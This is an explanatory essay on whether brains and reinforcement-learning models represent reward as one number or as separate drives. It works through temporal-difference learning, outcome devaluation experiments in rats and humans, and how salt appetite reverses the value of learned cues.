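# Separate drives or a single reward: how brains and models represent what is worth having

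## What separates one reward from many drives?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists studied how food, water and shocks change what animals do. From the 1980s, computer scientists turned some of their ideas into algorithms, which neuroscientists then used to interpret the firing of brain cells that release dopamine. In the standard theory, reward is a single number. But an animal needs food, water, salt and safety. Extra food cannot make up for a lack of water, and how much the animal wants each depends on the state of its body. It isn't obvious whether this difference changes how an animal learns and chooses, or only how theorists write their equations.

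### Reward, value and the prediction error

At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions in each state. A sensible agent cares about more than the next reward, so in the theory it maximises a discounted sum of rewards, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a number γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 after one step of delay and as 8.1 after two. The value of a state is the discounted sum the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy.

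The agent doesn't know these values and has to estimate them. It could wait to see how everything turns out, but there is a quicker way, which Sutton (1988) illustrates with a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday when asked on Monday, and 75% when asked on Tuesday. The forecaster can already raise the estimate for days like that Monday, without waiting for Saturday. Temporal-difference learning works this way, using each estimate to correct the one before it:

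$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ the state it has reached, r the reward it received on the way and V its current estimate of value. The reward prediction error δ is what the agent got, plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. The learning rate α sets how far one error moves the estimate.

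Suppose a hungry rat hears a tone one step before it gets a pellet worth 10, with α at 0.2 and γ at 0.9. The pellet is an unconditioned stimulus (US), which matters to the rat without any training. The tone is a conditioned stimulus (CS), which comes to matter because it predicts the pellet. On the first trial the tone has a value of 0, so the pellet produces an error of 10 and the tone's value rises to 2. On the second trial the error is 8 and the value rises to 3.6. After many trials the value settles near 10 and the pellet produces almost no error. If nothing warns the rat of the tone, the start of the tone now produces an error of 9 (0.9 times 10, minus 0). If the experimenter withholds the pellet, the error is −10.

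Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in much the same pattern, as LibreTexts' *Dopamine and Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* describes. Before training, they fire in a burst at the reward. After training, they fire in a burst at the cue and pause if the reward doesn't arrive. This match is a large part of why neuroscientists take the theory seriously. But the 10 in the sums doesn't show what kind of reward it stands for, so a pellet worth 10 and a drink worth 10 teach the rat the same thing.

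### A single number, or a drive for each need

In 2004, Richard Sutton, who did much to found the field, stated the case for a single number in its most general form. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of one number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) examined the hypothesis formally in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and found that it holds for goals that meet certain conditions. The hypothesis is about how goals can be described. It doesn't require any cell or signal in a brain to carry the number, and the number can depend on how hungry the agent is.

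An older theory in psychology held that need powers behaviour. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, tried to derive the behaviour of mammals from a list of quantitative postulates. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, he proposed that an animal forms a habit when a response closely accompanies a fall in the bodily signals of a need. A rat that presses a lever, eats and becomes less hungry will tend to press again. Hull calculated the tendency to respond by multiplying habit strength by drive and by terms for the intensity of the cue, the amount of food and the delay before it comes. A rat with no drive therefore does nothing, however well it has learned. Hull thought that drive peaks at about 59 hours without food and then declines as the animal weakens.

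"Drive" now usually means a signal for one bodily need, which grows with the deficit, while "internal state" means the current levels of the things that drives track, such as water and energy. Hull's drive was less specific. He held that at least some needs partly power habits the animal learned under a different need, so thirst might help to move a rat along a path it had learned for food. He also proposed that each need has its own internal stimulus, which gets stronger with the need and which the animal can learn to respond to, much as it responds to a tone. Need therefore has two effects in his theory, which Niv (2007), in *Cost, Benefit, Tonic, Phasic*, distinguishes as the energizing and directing effects of motivation. The energizing effect makes a rat press a lever faster, and the directing effect makes it choose one lever over another.

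### Two levers

A rat is in a box with two levers. The left one gives a food pellet and the right one gives a sip of water. The trial ends after one press, so there is no later reward to discount. The pellet and the water are different outcomes. An outcome is the specific thing an action leads to, as distinct from how good that thing is.

An experimenter trains the rat while it is both hungry and thirsty. Its internal state sets a drive weight for each kind of outcome, say 10 for a pellet of food and 6 for a sip of water. The rat then eats its fill away from the levers, so its food weight drops to 0 while its water weight stays at 6. (Dry food would probably make a real rat thirstier, which would widen the gap between the two weights.) When the experimenter puts the rat back in the box, which lever does it press first?

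Suppose that during training the rat stored one value for each lever, 10 for the left (food) and 6 for the right (water). The meal has changed neither value, because the temporal-difference update changes a lever's value only when the rat presses that lever and something follows. So the rat presses left, for food it doesn't want. The reward is now 0, so the error is −10, and with a learning rate α of 0.2 the stored value falls to 8. A second press lowers it to 6.4 and a third to 5.12, which is below 6, so the rat goes for water on the fourth trial. A higher learning rate would reduce the number of wasted presses (with α at 0.5, the rat switches after one), but the rat would always make at least one.

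A stored estimate like this is called a cached value, and this kind of learning is called "model-free" because the animal needs no model of what leads to what. A cached value takes little computation to use, but it discards information about the specific outcomes of actions, as *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits* points out. The rat in the example never recorded that the 10 came from food, so it cannot lower the left lever's value to account for the meal.

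Now suppose that the rat keeps food and water apart. For the left lever it stores one unit of food and no water, and for the right lever no food and one unit of water. It has learned from a vector reward, a list with one number for each kind of outcome, and it runs the same temporal-difference update separately on each entry. When it has to choose, it multiplies each entry by the current drive weight and adds the results:

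$$V = w_{\text{food}}V_{\text{food}} + w_{\text{water}}V_{\text{water}}$$

In training, this gives 10 for the left lever and 6 for the right. After the meal it gives 0 and 6, so the rat presses right on the first trial without having to change any of its stored values.

While the weights stay fixed, the two rats agree on every trial if they have equal learning rates and starting points. The single reward is then the weighted sum of the separate rewards, and the single prediction error is the same weighted sum of the separate errors. The scalar learner adds food and water together before it stores a value, whereas the vector learner stores a value for each and adds them later, so the two can differ only if the weights change between storing and adding. Both end up comparing one number per lever, so a rat's ability to rank food against water is not evidence for either kind of learner.

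What the weights multiply also matters. A crude version of Hull's theory might have one general drive, the sum of hunger and thirst, and no internal stimuli to guide behavior. Suppose drive is 16 in training and 6 after the meal, and habit strength is 0.625 for the left lever and 0.375 for the right. In training the products are 10 and 6, as before. After the meal they are 3.75 and 2.25, so the rat is more sluggish but still prefers food. A change in general drive can alter how hard an animal works, but it can't reverse a preference, because drive multiplies both habit strengths equally.

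To reverse the preference, the change has to affect the food lever without affecting the water lever. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) has the same requirement for learned cues. In the model, a factor κ, which reflects the current state of the body, adjusts a cue's motivational pull without any relearning. Satiety puts κ below 1, appetite puts it above 1, and at exactly 1 the model reduces to ordinary temporal-difference learning. But κ applies to a cue that goes with a relevant reward, so the brain needs some record of which cue goes with which reward. That record need not be an orderly list of values, but it must contain more than the number 10.

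### Looking ahead gives the same answer

A third rat stores no values for the levers. It knows that the left lever leads to a pellet and the right lever to water, and before pressing either, it predicts what would happen and considers how much it wants that result now. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* describes this kind of planning as combining predicted outcomes with separately learned information about what those outcomes are currently worth. After the meal, the pellet is worth 0 and the water 6, so this rat also presses right at once.

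| What the rat has stored | Left and right in training | Left and right after the meal | First press after the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cached value per lever | 10 and 6 | 10 and 6 | Left |
| Separate food and water values | 10 and 6 | 0 and 6 | Right |
| A model of what each lever gives | 10 and 6 | 0 and 6 | Right |

An immediate switch to water is therefore evidence against the first row, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two. An animal may well use more than one method. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that the brain contains both a caching system, which is computationally simpler, and a planning system, which uses experience more flexibly. A rat could choose the water lever by planning while its caching system still holds an outdated value of 10 for food.

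Other tests do separate a planner from a rat with stored food and water values. Suppose the left lever gives banana pellets, and the hungry rat has recently been sick after eating some. A planner can lower the value of banana pellets alone. A rat with a single entry for food can't do this by changing its drive weights, because a lower food weight would put it off every other food as well. It would need a separate entry for banana pellets. Experiments on outcome devaluation, which make one outcome less wanted and then check whether the animal still works for it, often rely on distinctions about this fine.

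Another test changes the environment instead of the rat's needs. The experimenter moves the levers to the ends of two corridors and trains the rat, hungry and thirsty again, to choose between the corridors at a fork. The experimenter then swaps the two outcomes and places the rat directly in front of each lever so that it discovers the swap. Back at the fork, a rat that plans uses what it just learned and takes the right-hand corridor for food. A rat that relies on stored values still associates food with the left-hand corridor, so it goes the wrong way until it has walked the route and corrected its estimate.

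A plain cached value can also pass the original test if the rat treats its own hunger as part of the state s, storing one number for "left lever, hungry" and another for "left lever, full". If the experimenter had also trained it on some full days, it would switch to water immediately, with no vector and no planning. It fails in the example only because it has never encountered the levers when full. Niv, Joel and Dayan argue in *A normative perspective on motivation* that habits in general direct behaviour properly only in the motivational states that training included. The most telling experiments are therefore those in which an animal picks the right thing in a bodily state it has never been in before.

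The claim that reward is one number, or many, can be about what the brain represents, how it learns, or what is formally required, and each version calls for different evidence. The claim about representation concerns whether some neurons carry the value of food separately from the value of water, which recordings could in principle settle. Even if rats do keep these values apart, they could learn them through a separate prediction error for each, through a single shared error, or by building a model and planning with it. The formal claim concerns whether any pattern of choices exists that one number could not reproduce, even if that number could depend on the whole internal state. This is a mathematical question that can be studied without animal data, and a proof that one number is always enough would still leave open whether rats store food and water values separately.

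## Do animals act for particular outcomes?

A hungry rat that presses a lever for pellets may do so to get the pellets, or because pressing was rewarded in the past. Nobody can tell which by watching the rat while it still wants the pellets. The standard test is outcome devaluation.

### Why the test needs two foods and an empty dispenser

The usual version has three stages. First, the experimenter trains a hungry rat on two actions that each earn a different food, say a left lever for pellets and a right lever for sucrose solution. Second, away from the levers, the experimenter devalues one of the foods, either by letting the rat eat some pellets and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, or by letting it eat as many pellets as it likes. Third, the experimenter returns the rat to the levers, which no longer deliver anything, and counts how often it presses each one.

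The third stage looks odd, because the rat is working for foods that never arrive. But if the levers still delivered food, a rat with nothing more than a cached value for each lever could pass the test. It would stop pressing left after a few unwanted pellets. With the dispensers empty, every press earns 0. If both cached values start at 10, the first press on either lever produces an error of −10, so nothing in the test itself can teach the rat to avoid the pellet lever in particular. A preference for the sucrose lever in the first few minutes has to come from what the rat already knew about which lever gives which food. (Psychologists call testing without the reward "extinction". All pressing dies away eventually, so the tests are short.)

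An experiment by Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, shows how much this precaution matters. Sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in sequence, a lever press and a chain pull in one order or the other, to get sucrose. Eight of them received lithium chloride straight after their only sucrose session. The other eight received it six hours later, a delay that kept the sucrose from losing its value. The next day, with no sucrose available, the first group performed the second action less than the control group but the first action about as often. Later the experimenters let the rats earn sucrose again. The two groups started out alike, and then the first group quickly cut back on both actions. Anyone who had run only that last test could easily have concluded that a memory of the sucrose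 controlled both actions all along. (The first action did fall in the no-food test if the rats had tasted sucrose again after the illness, an effect the researchers call incentive learning.)

The second food is included because a rat that has been ill, or has just had a large meal, may do less of everything. If it presses less for pellets but keeps pressing for sucrose, nausea, sluggishness and a general loss of appetite are poor explanations, since they should reduce pressing on both levers.

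### Making a food repellent

In Adams and Dickinson (1981), *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, hungry rats pressed a single lever for one food and got a second food regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and strictly alternated within each session in the second. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls in a test without food.

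The control group makes this result hard to explain away. Those rats had also learned to avoid a familiar food, and later tests confirmed that their aversion was about as strong. The groups differed in whether the lever had produced the food they disliked. A cached value for the lever can't explain the result, because the aversion training happened without the lever and so left that value unchanged. Separate cached values for different bodily states can't explain it either, because the rats had never pressed the lever while they disliked the food.

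With a single lever, though, the comparison is between groups of animals. From 1985, Robert Rescorla and Ruth Colwill made the comparison within each animal. In a later version described by Balleine and colleagues, Rescorla gave hungry rats a lever and a chain. For each rat, one produced pellets and the other sucrose. He paired one of the foods with illness once, then let the rats choose between the two actions when neither produced food. They performed the action that had earned the devalued food significantly less. Each rat therefore distinguished between the two actions by the food each had produced, even though its surroundings and bodily state were the same for both.

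### Eating one food until it palls

A meal also changes what a food is worth, though less drastically than illness. Eating a food lowers its appeal more than it lowers the appeal of other foods, which is called sensory-specific satiety. Someone who can't face another mouthful of the main course may therefore still want pudding. Barbara Rolls, Edmund Rolls and colleagues studied this effect in people in the early 1980s. After eating one food until they were full, people rated it as less pleasant, while their ratings of foods they hadn't eaten changed much less. They also ate more at a second course if it was a different food.

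*Cafeteria diet impairs expression of sensory-specific satiety and stimulus-outcome learning* points out that mice, rats and monkeys all turn to another food after filling up on one. Animals that get a variety of foods also gain weight faster than animals that get only one. It seems that animals stop eating partly because they get bored with the particular food, and that a new food partly relieves this boredom.

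Satiety is useful to experimenters because it is temporary, so they can test the same rat twice. *Junk Food Exposure Disrupts Selection of Food-Seeking Actions in Rats* gives a typical procedure. A rat spends an hour alone with as much as it wants of either chocolate pellets or sweetened condensed milk. It then goes straight into a box with both levers for five minutes, during which no food arrives. Two days later, it fills up on the other food and takes the test again. A rat that prefers one lever should press it both times, while a rat working for particular foods should switch levers.

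Experimenters also check that the meal made the animals want that food less. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, one group of rats with brain lesions ate 9.9 g on average beforehand and another ate 5.5 g, but both strongly preferred the lever for the food they hadn't eaten. When the experimenters then offered both foods, each group ate less of the one it had just filled up on, which matched its preference at the levers.

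Balleine and Dickinson (2000), in *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, used the same method to find out where the brain stores information about a food's value. They damaged a part of the cortex that processes taste and trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain for pellets and a starch solution. The damaged rats learned both actions normally. Satiety had less effect than usual on which action they chose, but only when the test withheld food. Apparently, the rats could still notice, on eating a food, that they no longer wanted it, but had trouble recalling this when the food wasn't there.

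People also pass the test. Valentin, Dickinson and O'Doherty (2007), in *Determining the Neural Substrates of Goal-Directed Learning in the Human Brain*, scanned people who had learned to choose between actions that led to different foods. The participants then ate their fill of one food and made the same kind of choices again without receiving any food. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, differed depending on whether a person was choosing the action for the food they had eaten their fill of or the action for a food they still wanted.

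### When devaluation changes nothing

Animals sometimes keep working for a food they no longer want. Psychologists call this behaviour a habit, which they usually think of as a direct link from a cue to a response, so that the sight of a lever triggers a press and the food plays no part. A cached value differs slightly because it records how good the result was, but neither represents which outcome the action earns.

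Rats with moderate training on a lever usually pass the devaluation test, but in several experiments, rats with a great deal of training failed it. They start to fail sooner if food becomes available after a certain amount of time (an interval schedule) than if it depends on the number of presses (a ratio schedule). Long training doesn't always have this effect. In *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Colwill and Rescorla, 1985), the rats still passed the test.

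Brain lesions give firmer evidence that animals can seek rewards without using the identity of the outcome. The review *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making* reports that animals with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, still press levers for food and approach the food port at a signal. But if an experimenter devalues the food, they carry on as before. We can therefore infer little about how an animal represents food from the fact that it works for it.

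In people, the effect of long training has been hard to find. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009 in 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. Those trained for three days were less sensitive to devaluation than those trained for one. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues described five attempts of their own, none of which produced the effect convincingly.

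| What people worked for | Number of people | Shortest and longest training | Did longer training make people less sensitive to devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 and 33 trials per cue | No (p = 0.19) |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 and 96 trials per cue | No clear effect (p = 0.062) |
| Pictures of coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per cue | No (p = 0.21) |
| M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | 1 day and 3 days | No |
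| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 1 day and 3 days | No |

In the shock experiment, disconnecting the electrodes from one wrist devalued the outcome of avoiding a shock there. People then made 74% fewer responses to the cue for that wrist, but only 2% fewer to the cue for the wrist that was still connected. In the noise experiment, the borderline result came from the group with an intermediate amount of training, and the most-trained group was no less sensitive than the least-trained group.

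The last two experiments in the table copied Tricomi's procedure closely. In the one with M&Ms and Fritos, the one-day group made about 1,900 presses each in training and the three-day group about 8,600. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they didn't want any more. In the test, the one-day group's rate fell by 0.24 presses a second for that snack and rose by 0.42 for the other. The three-day group's rate fell by 0.40 and rose by 0.44, so if anything, the people with more practice adjusted more.

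Tricomi later joined a team that repeated the procedure with more than 300 people at four laboratories, using a preregistered analysis (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022, *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*). Longer training had no significant effect at any site. When the team pooled these results with the earlier ones, the standardised effect of devaluation was 0.54 after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. That difference is in the predicted direction but could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Longer training might have an effect too small to detect even with this many people, but the large effect in the original 31 looks unlikely to be typical.

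Pool and colleagues also considered stress as an explanation. People who reported little emotional stress seemed to become habitual with more training, whereas those who reported a lot were already habitual after moderate training. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and only some participants filled in the questionnaires, so the role of stress is best treated as a hypothesis.

One procedure has succeeded in inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a game that people played on their phones instead of in the laboratory, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had trained more and collected more rewards, so repetition alone can't explain the results.

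Recent work has cast doubt on the tests for habits. Besides devaluation, the other standard test is to change the rules so that responding prevents a reward instead of earning it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test doesn't detect the effect of long training in people either. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that if the devaluation procedure is too weak, a person may still want the outcome and sensibly keep working for it, which the experimenter will mistake for a habit. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports that in an earlier test, people whose behaviour seemed habitual turned out to know about the outcomes after all.

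These problems make one result of a devaluation test harder to interpret than the other. If an animal immediately works less for the devalued food but not for the other food, it must have used some record of which action earned which food. If it keeps working for the devalued food, it may have no such record, may have one but not use it, or may still want the food. So there is strong evidence that animals and people can act for particular outcomes, but much weaker evidence, at least in people, about when they stop doing so.

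### One hunger, two foods

None of this requires the brain to store one learned value for each drive. The satiety experiments are evidence against a simple version of that idea, because pellets and sucrose both relieve hunger.

Suppose a rat stores only how much each lever relieves its hunger, 1 for the pellet lever and 0.8 for the sucrose lever. With a hunger weight of 10, the levers are worth 10 and 8. After the rat eats pellets for an hour, its hunger weight drops to 6, so the levers are worth 6 and 4.8. It still prefers the pellet lever because a single multiplier, like Hull's general drive, can't change the order of the options. Real rats switch to the sucrose lever.

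The rat needs an entry for each food, and something that changes for one food and not the other. A minimal way to write this is

$$V = h\,(s_{\text{pellet}}V_{\text{pellet}} + s_{\text{sucrose}}V_{\text{sucrose}})$$

where h is the hunger weight and each s starts at 1 and falls as the rat eats that particular food. If an hour of pellets takes h from 10 to 6 and the pellet factor from 1 to 0.2, the pellet lever is now worth 1.2 and the sucrose lever 4.8, so the rat switches. Hunger still matters here, but it acts on top of a finer record of what each lever gives. Illness would fit the same scheme, with the factor for the guilty food falling to 0 or below.

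Thirsty rats can tell their actions apart even when the outcomes differ only in a flavour that matters little to them. When experimenters paired one flavour with illness, the rats became less likely to perform the action that had earned it than the action that had earned the other flavour. When experimenters instead paired a flavour with sucrose, the rats favoured the action that had earned it. Separate drives for nutrients such as protein and sugar might explain why rats treat pellets and sucrose differently, but they would not explain these results, because both flavours came in drinks that relieved the same thirst. A separate drive for every flavour could explain them, but "drive" would then no longer mean a signal for a bodily need.

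Recordings from single neurons show similar detail. Edmund Rolls and colleagues found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques that fired at the taste of a food when the monkey was hungry. As the monkey ate its fill of that food, the neurons stopped responding to it but still responded to other foods. If their firing had depended only on how hungry the monkey was, they would have stopped responding to all of them. But these monkeys were tasting the food, whereas a rat at a lever has to anticipate a food that isn't there. Some groups of neurons in the basolateral amygdala respond selectively to particular foods, but *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making* treats it as an open question how far such groups also represent the specific food an animal expects while it is deciding what to do.

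## Can a new need change value without new learning?

In many devaluation experiments, the animal tastes the food in its new bodily state before the test. A rat that eats pellets until it is full learns from the last few what pellets are like on a full stomach. A stricter test puts the animal in a bodily state it has never been in, then gives it nothing to taste before it acts. Such tests with salt and with ordinary food seem to give conflicting results.

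### A cue for salt

Laboratory rats almost never run short of sodium because their chow contains plenty. In 1968, Krieckhaus and Wolf found that rats short of sodium pressed a lever more if the lever had previously been paired with salt water. According to *Ingestive Classics*, from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, rats in this line of work that were short of sodium for the first time worked to get it even though there was no salt to taste. That points to an innate link between the need and the taste. But it wasn't clear whether the cue itself had become attractive, or whether a need could overcome a strong dislike.

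Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested both points in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. One lever slid out of the wall with a sound before a squirt of 9% salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall appeared with a different sound before a squirt of 17% sucrose, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Touching the levers had no effect, so they were only cues.

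After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sucrose lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected them with a diuretic and a hormone, which together mimic the signals of sodium deficiency. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it (p = 0.008). The rats treated the sucrose lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the need hadn't just made them more likely to chew any lever.

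The experimenters squirted salt again only after this. The rats' tongue and paw movements that go with pleasant tastes were now 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day. Several days later, once the rats' sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less.

A cached value can't explain either change. Before the first test, every experience of the salt lever had been bad. Before the last test, the rats' most recent tastes of the 9% solution had been good, which could only have raised the lever's value. Separate cached values for different bodily states can't explain the changes either, because the rats had never been short of sodium before. They must have stored more about the taste that followed the lever than that it was unpleasant.

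A new need can change the value of a place as well as a lever. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another. When they later chose between the compartments with no drinks in either, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. Swapping the two groups' states reversed their preferences.

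### A lever for food

In 1992, Bernard Balleine reported that rats could fail to act on a new need. He tested them with a lever that no longer delivered food. Rats that had learned to press it for food while hungry still pressed often when full, and rats that had learned while full pressed slowly when hungry. They adjusted only if they had already eaten the food in the new state. Psychologists call this experience incentive learning, because the animal learns how good the food is in that state. Steven Byrnes, who studies the neuroscience of motivation to learn how to control the motives of future AI, discusses the experiment in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024).

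Balleine and Anthony Dickinson also described a version with hunger and thirst. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for pellets. When they were later tested thirsty, with neither action delivering anything, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Another group, which had received both sugar water and pellets while thirsty before any lever or chain training, pressed much more than they pulled. These rats had never used the lever while thirsty before the test, so they must have combined two separate lessons, that sugar water is good when thirsty and that the lever gives sugar water.

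Shipley and Colwill failed to reproduce this result in 1996. Their rats chose the sugar water at once, without incentive learning. But they had used a weaker solution, and when Dickinson and Balleine diluted theirs, their rats didn't need incentive learning either. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which every laboratory rat has drunk when thirsty.

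A rat may therefore have already learned in ordinary life what the experimenter thinks it doesn't know. Byrnes raises the same possibility for salt, though he doesn't think it's the most likely explanation. The rats may at times have been slightly short of sodium and eaten slightly salty feed. A faint memory of that feed would also have to outweigh at least 50 recent squirts of something disgusting.

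### Is the difference between cues and actions?

Researchers usually reconcile these findings by proposing that a need directly changes how strongly a Pavlovian cue attracts an animal, whereas an instrumental action depends on the animal's memory of how good the outcome was. The animal can update that memory only by tasting the outcome again. Robinson and Berridge take roughly this view, noting that in earlier experiments, rats with their first salt appetite did not perform actions that would earn salt until they had tasted it in that state.

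This seems to leave Krieckhaus and Wolf's result unexplained, because their rats were pressing a lever. In 1983, Dickinson and Nicholas tested whether rats press in order to get salt. In Byrnes's simplified account, one group pressed a lever for salt water and received plain water for free, while the other pressed for plain water and received salt water for free. The experimenters then induced a salt appetite and tested both groups with no drinks available. If the rats had been pressing to get salt, the first group should have pressed more, but the groups pressed equally. The need for salt made both groups press more, and the increase was larger if they had tasted more salt in training. The cage itself seems to have become a cue for salt, so that the need increased pressing regardless of what the lever had delivered. This result also makes it unlikely that salt is simply a special case, since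 the need again did not favour the action that had produced what the rats needed.

But one of Balleine's observations fits the reconciliation less well. His rats had to press the lever, walk to the food tray and push open a flap. Pushing the flap is as much an action as pressing the lever, yet it didn't require incentive learning. The full rats that kept pressing the lever rarely opened the flap, while the hungry rats that pressed at a low rate opened it often.

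The flap may have smelled of food and so acted as a cue. But in a 1995 follow-up, incentive learning had a slight effect on the action closest to the food and a larger effect on the more distant one, which looks more like a difference of degree. Balleine and colleagues' two-action sequences fit this pattern, since only the earlier action needed incentive learning, whether it was the lever press or the chain pull.

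The rule still holds if a lever next to food counts as a cue as well as a tool, but then the explanation depends mostly on how close the lever is to the food. In the salt experiment, the squirt came just as the lever went back into the wall, so there was no gap. A useful test would be to put a few seconds and a distraction between the lever and the salt. If cues are special, the rats should still rush to the lever, but if closeness is what matters, they should respond much less.

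### Why multiplying is not enough

Before the 2013 experiment, Zhang and colleagues had already proposed an equation for how a need might change a cue's pull directly. It builds on an idea from the 1980s by the psychologist Frederick Toates, which *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes. Food is more appealing to a hungry animal, and Toates suggested that the same is true of cues for food. In the model, the pull of a cue is

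$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t,\kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here r is the learned reward, V is the ordinary cached value of what comes next, and κ is the model's factor for the state of the body, which is always positive. The model allows two ways of adjusting the reward:

$$\tilde r = \kappa r_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde r = r_t + \log\kappa$$

Neither changes the learned values underneath, so the pull can return to normal when the body does.

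Suppose training has given the salt cue a learned reward of −1.3 (the level that Zhang and colleagues use in their simulations for a bad outcome) and nothing of value follows the salt. Using natural logarithms, the two versions give:

| κ | Multiplying | Adding log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.13 | −3.60 |
| 1 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | −2.60 | −0.61 |
| 5 | −6.50 | 0.31 |

If a salt appetite raises κ to 5, multiplying the lever's learned value by κ makes the lever more repulsive. A very small κ brings the value close to 0, but the learned value is negative and κ is positive, so their product is always negative and the rat would at best be indifferent. Adding log κ instead makes the lever attractive once κ passes about 3.7.

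A negative κ would also change the sign, but it would reverse the animal's ranking of different salt solutions. Suppose a mild, a medium and a strong solution are worth −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 would make the strong one the best, at 3. Adding 2.5 gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the mild solution is still the best. Zhang and colleagues think addition is closer to what happens when an animal's likes and dislikes reverse.

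Their own recordings didn't settle which version was right. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, a reward area of the brain, fired strongly to a tone for sucrose but not to a tone for very salty water. When the rats first had a salt appetite, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sucrose tone, before the rats had tasted any salt in that state. But a neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so low firing could mean either that a cue is bad or that it barely matters. Multiplying could explain a change from barely mattering to good. The rats in the 2013 experiment backed away from the salt lever before they sought it out, which is much stronger evidence that the lever's value changed from negative to positive.

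The rats did not go to the lever that predicted nothing. If log κ applied to every cue, that lever's attraction would have risen from 0 to 1.61, and the rats would have gone to it as well. That result supports the model's assumption that each need has its own κ and acts on its own cues.

The equation may also help explain the flap and the lever, although Zhang and colleagues intended it only for cues. κ changes only the immediate reward, so later rewards still enter through V at their old value. Taken literally, the equation implies that a new need should affect the last step before the food more than an earlier one.

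But the model doesn't explain why κ should be 5 for a salt-deprived rat and not 2, or why the body's state should sometimes add to value and sometimes multiply it. It's also unclear where in the brain κ would act. Zhang and colleagues link it to circuits that involve dopamine. Robinson and Berridge studied 21 other rats, divided among four conditions, and found that the salt cue and the appetite together greatly increased a marker of neural activity in these circuits. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of these circuits, had no effect on salt appetite. This makes it risky to treat κ as a measure of dopamine there, although an appetite for salt isn't the same as attraction to a salt cue.

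### Several reasons to like or dislike salt

Ben Smith described an alternative, the multiple-attribute model he developed with Read, in a comment on Byrnes's *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020). According to Smith, rats normally like moderately salty water and dislike very salty water. When they are short of sodium, they like both but still prefer the moderately salty water. If a single signal of sodium need set the value of salt, one would expect them to prefer the saltiest water. Smith and Read point to evidence that several pathways regulate salt. In their model, each pathway contributes its own value, and the total determines how much the rat wants the water.

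In an invented example with two attributes, a moderate and a strong sodium solution both score 1 for containing sodium. The strong one also scores 1.5 for being too concentrated, which always has a weight of −1. When a rat has plenty of sodium, the sodium weight is 0.2, so the moderate solution is worth 0.2 and the strong one −1.3. When the rat is short of sodium, the sodium weight rises to 2, so the moderate solution is worth 2 and the strong one 0.5. The strong solution has gone from bad to good but is still worse than the moderate one.

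The need only multiplied a positive weight, yet the total changed sign because the good part outgrew the bad part. The change added 1.8 to both solutions, just as log κ adds the same amount to each in the other model. So a vector reward can produce the extra term that Zhang and colleagues had to add by hand. For this to work before the rat tastes any salt, the brain must have stored the parts separately for the lever, since a rat that had stored only −1.3 couldn't later work out how much of it came from sodium. The weakness of the approach is that, with enough attributes and adjustable weights, it could fit almost any pattern of choices, so the case for it depends heavily on independent evidence for the pathways.

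### How could the brain know that salt is coming?

The circuits that monitor sodium are innate, but the rat learned what the lever means. Evolution couldn't have prepared a circuit for that particular lever. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, Byrnes asks how the innate circuits could detect that the rat is expecting salt.

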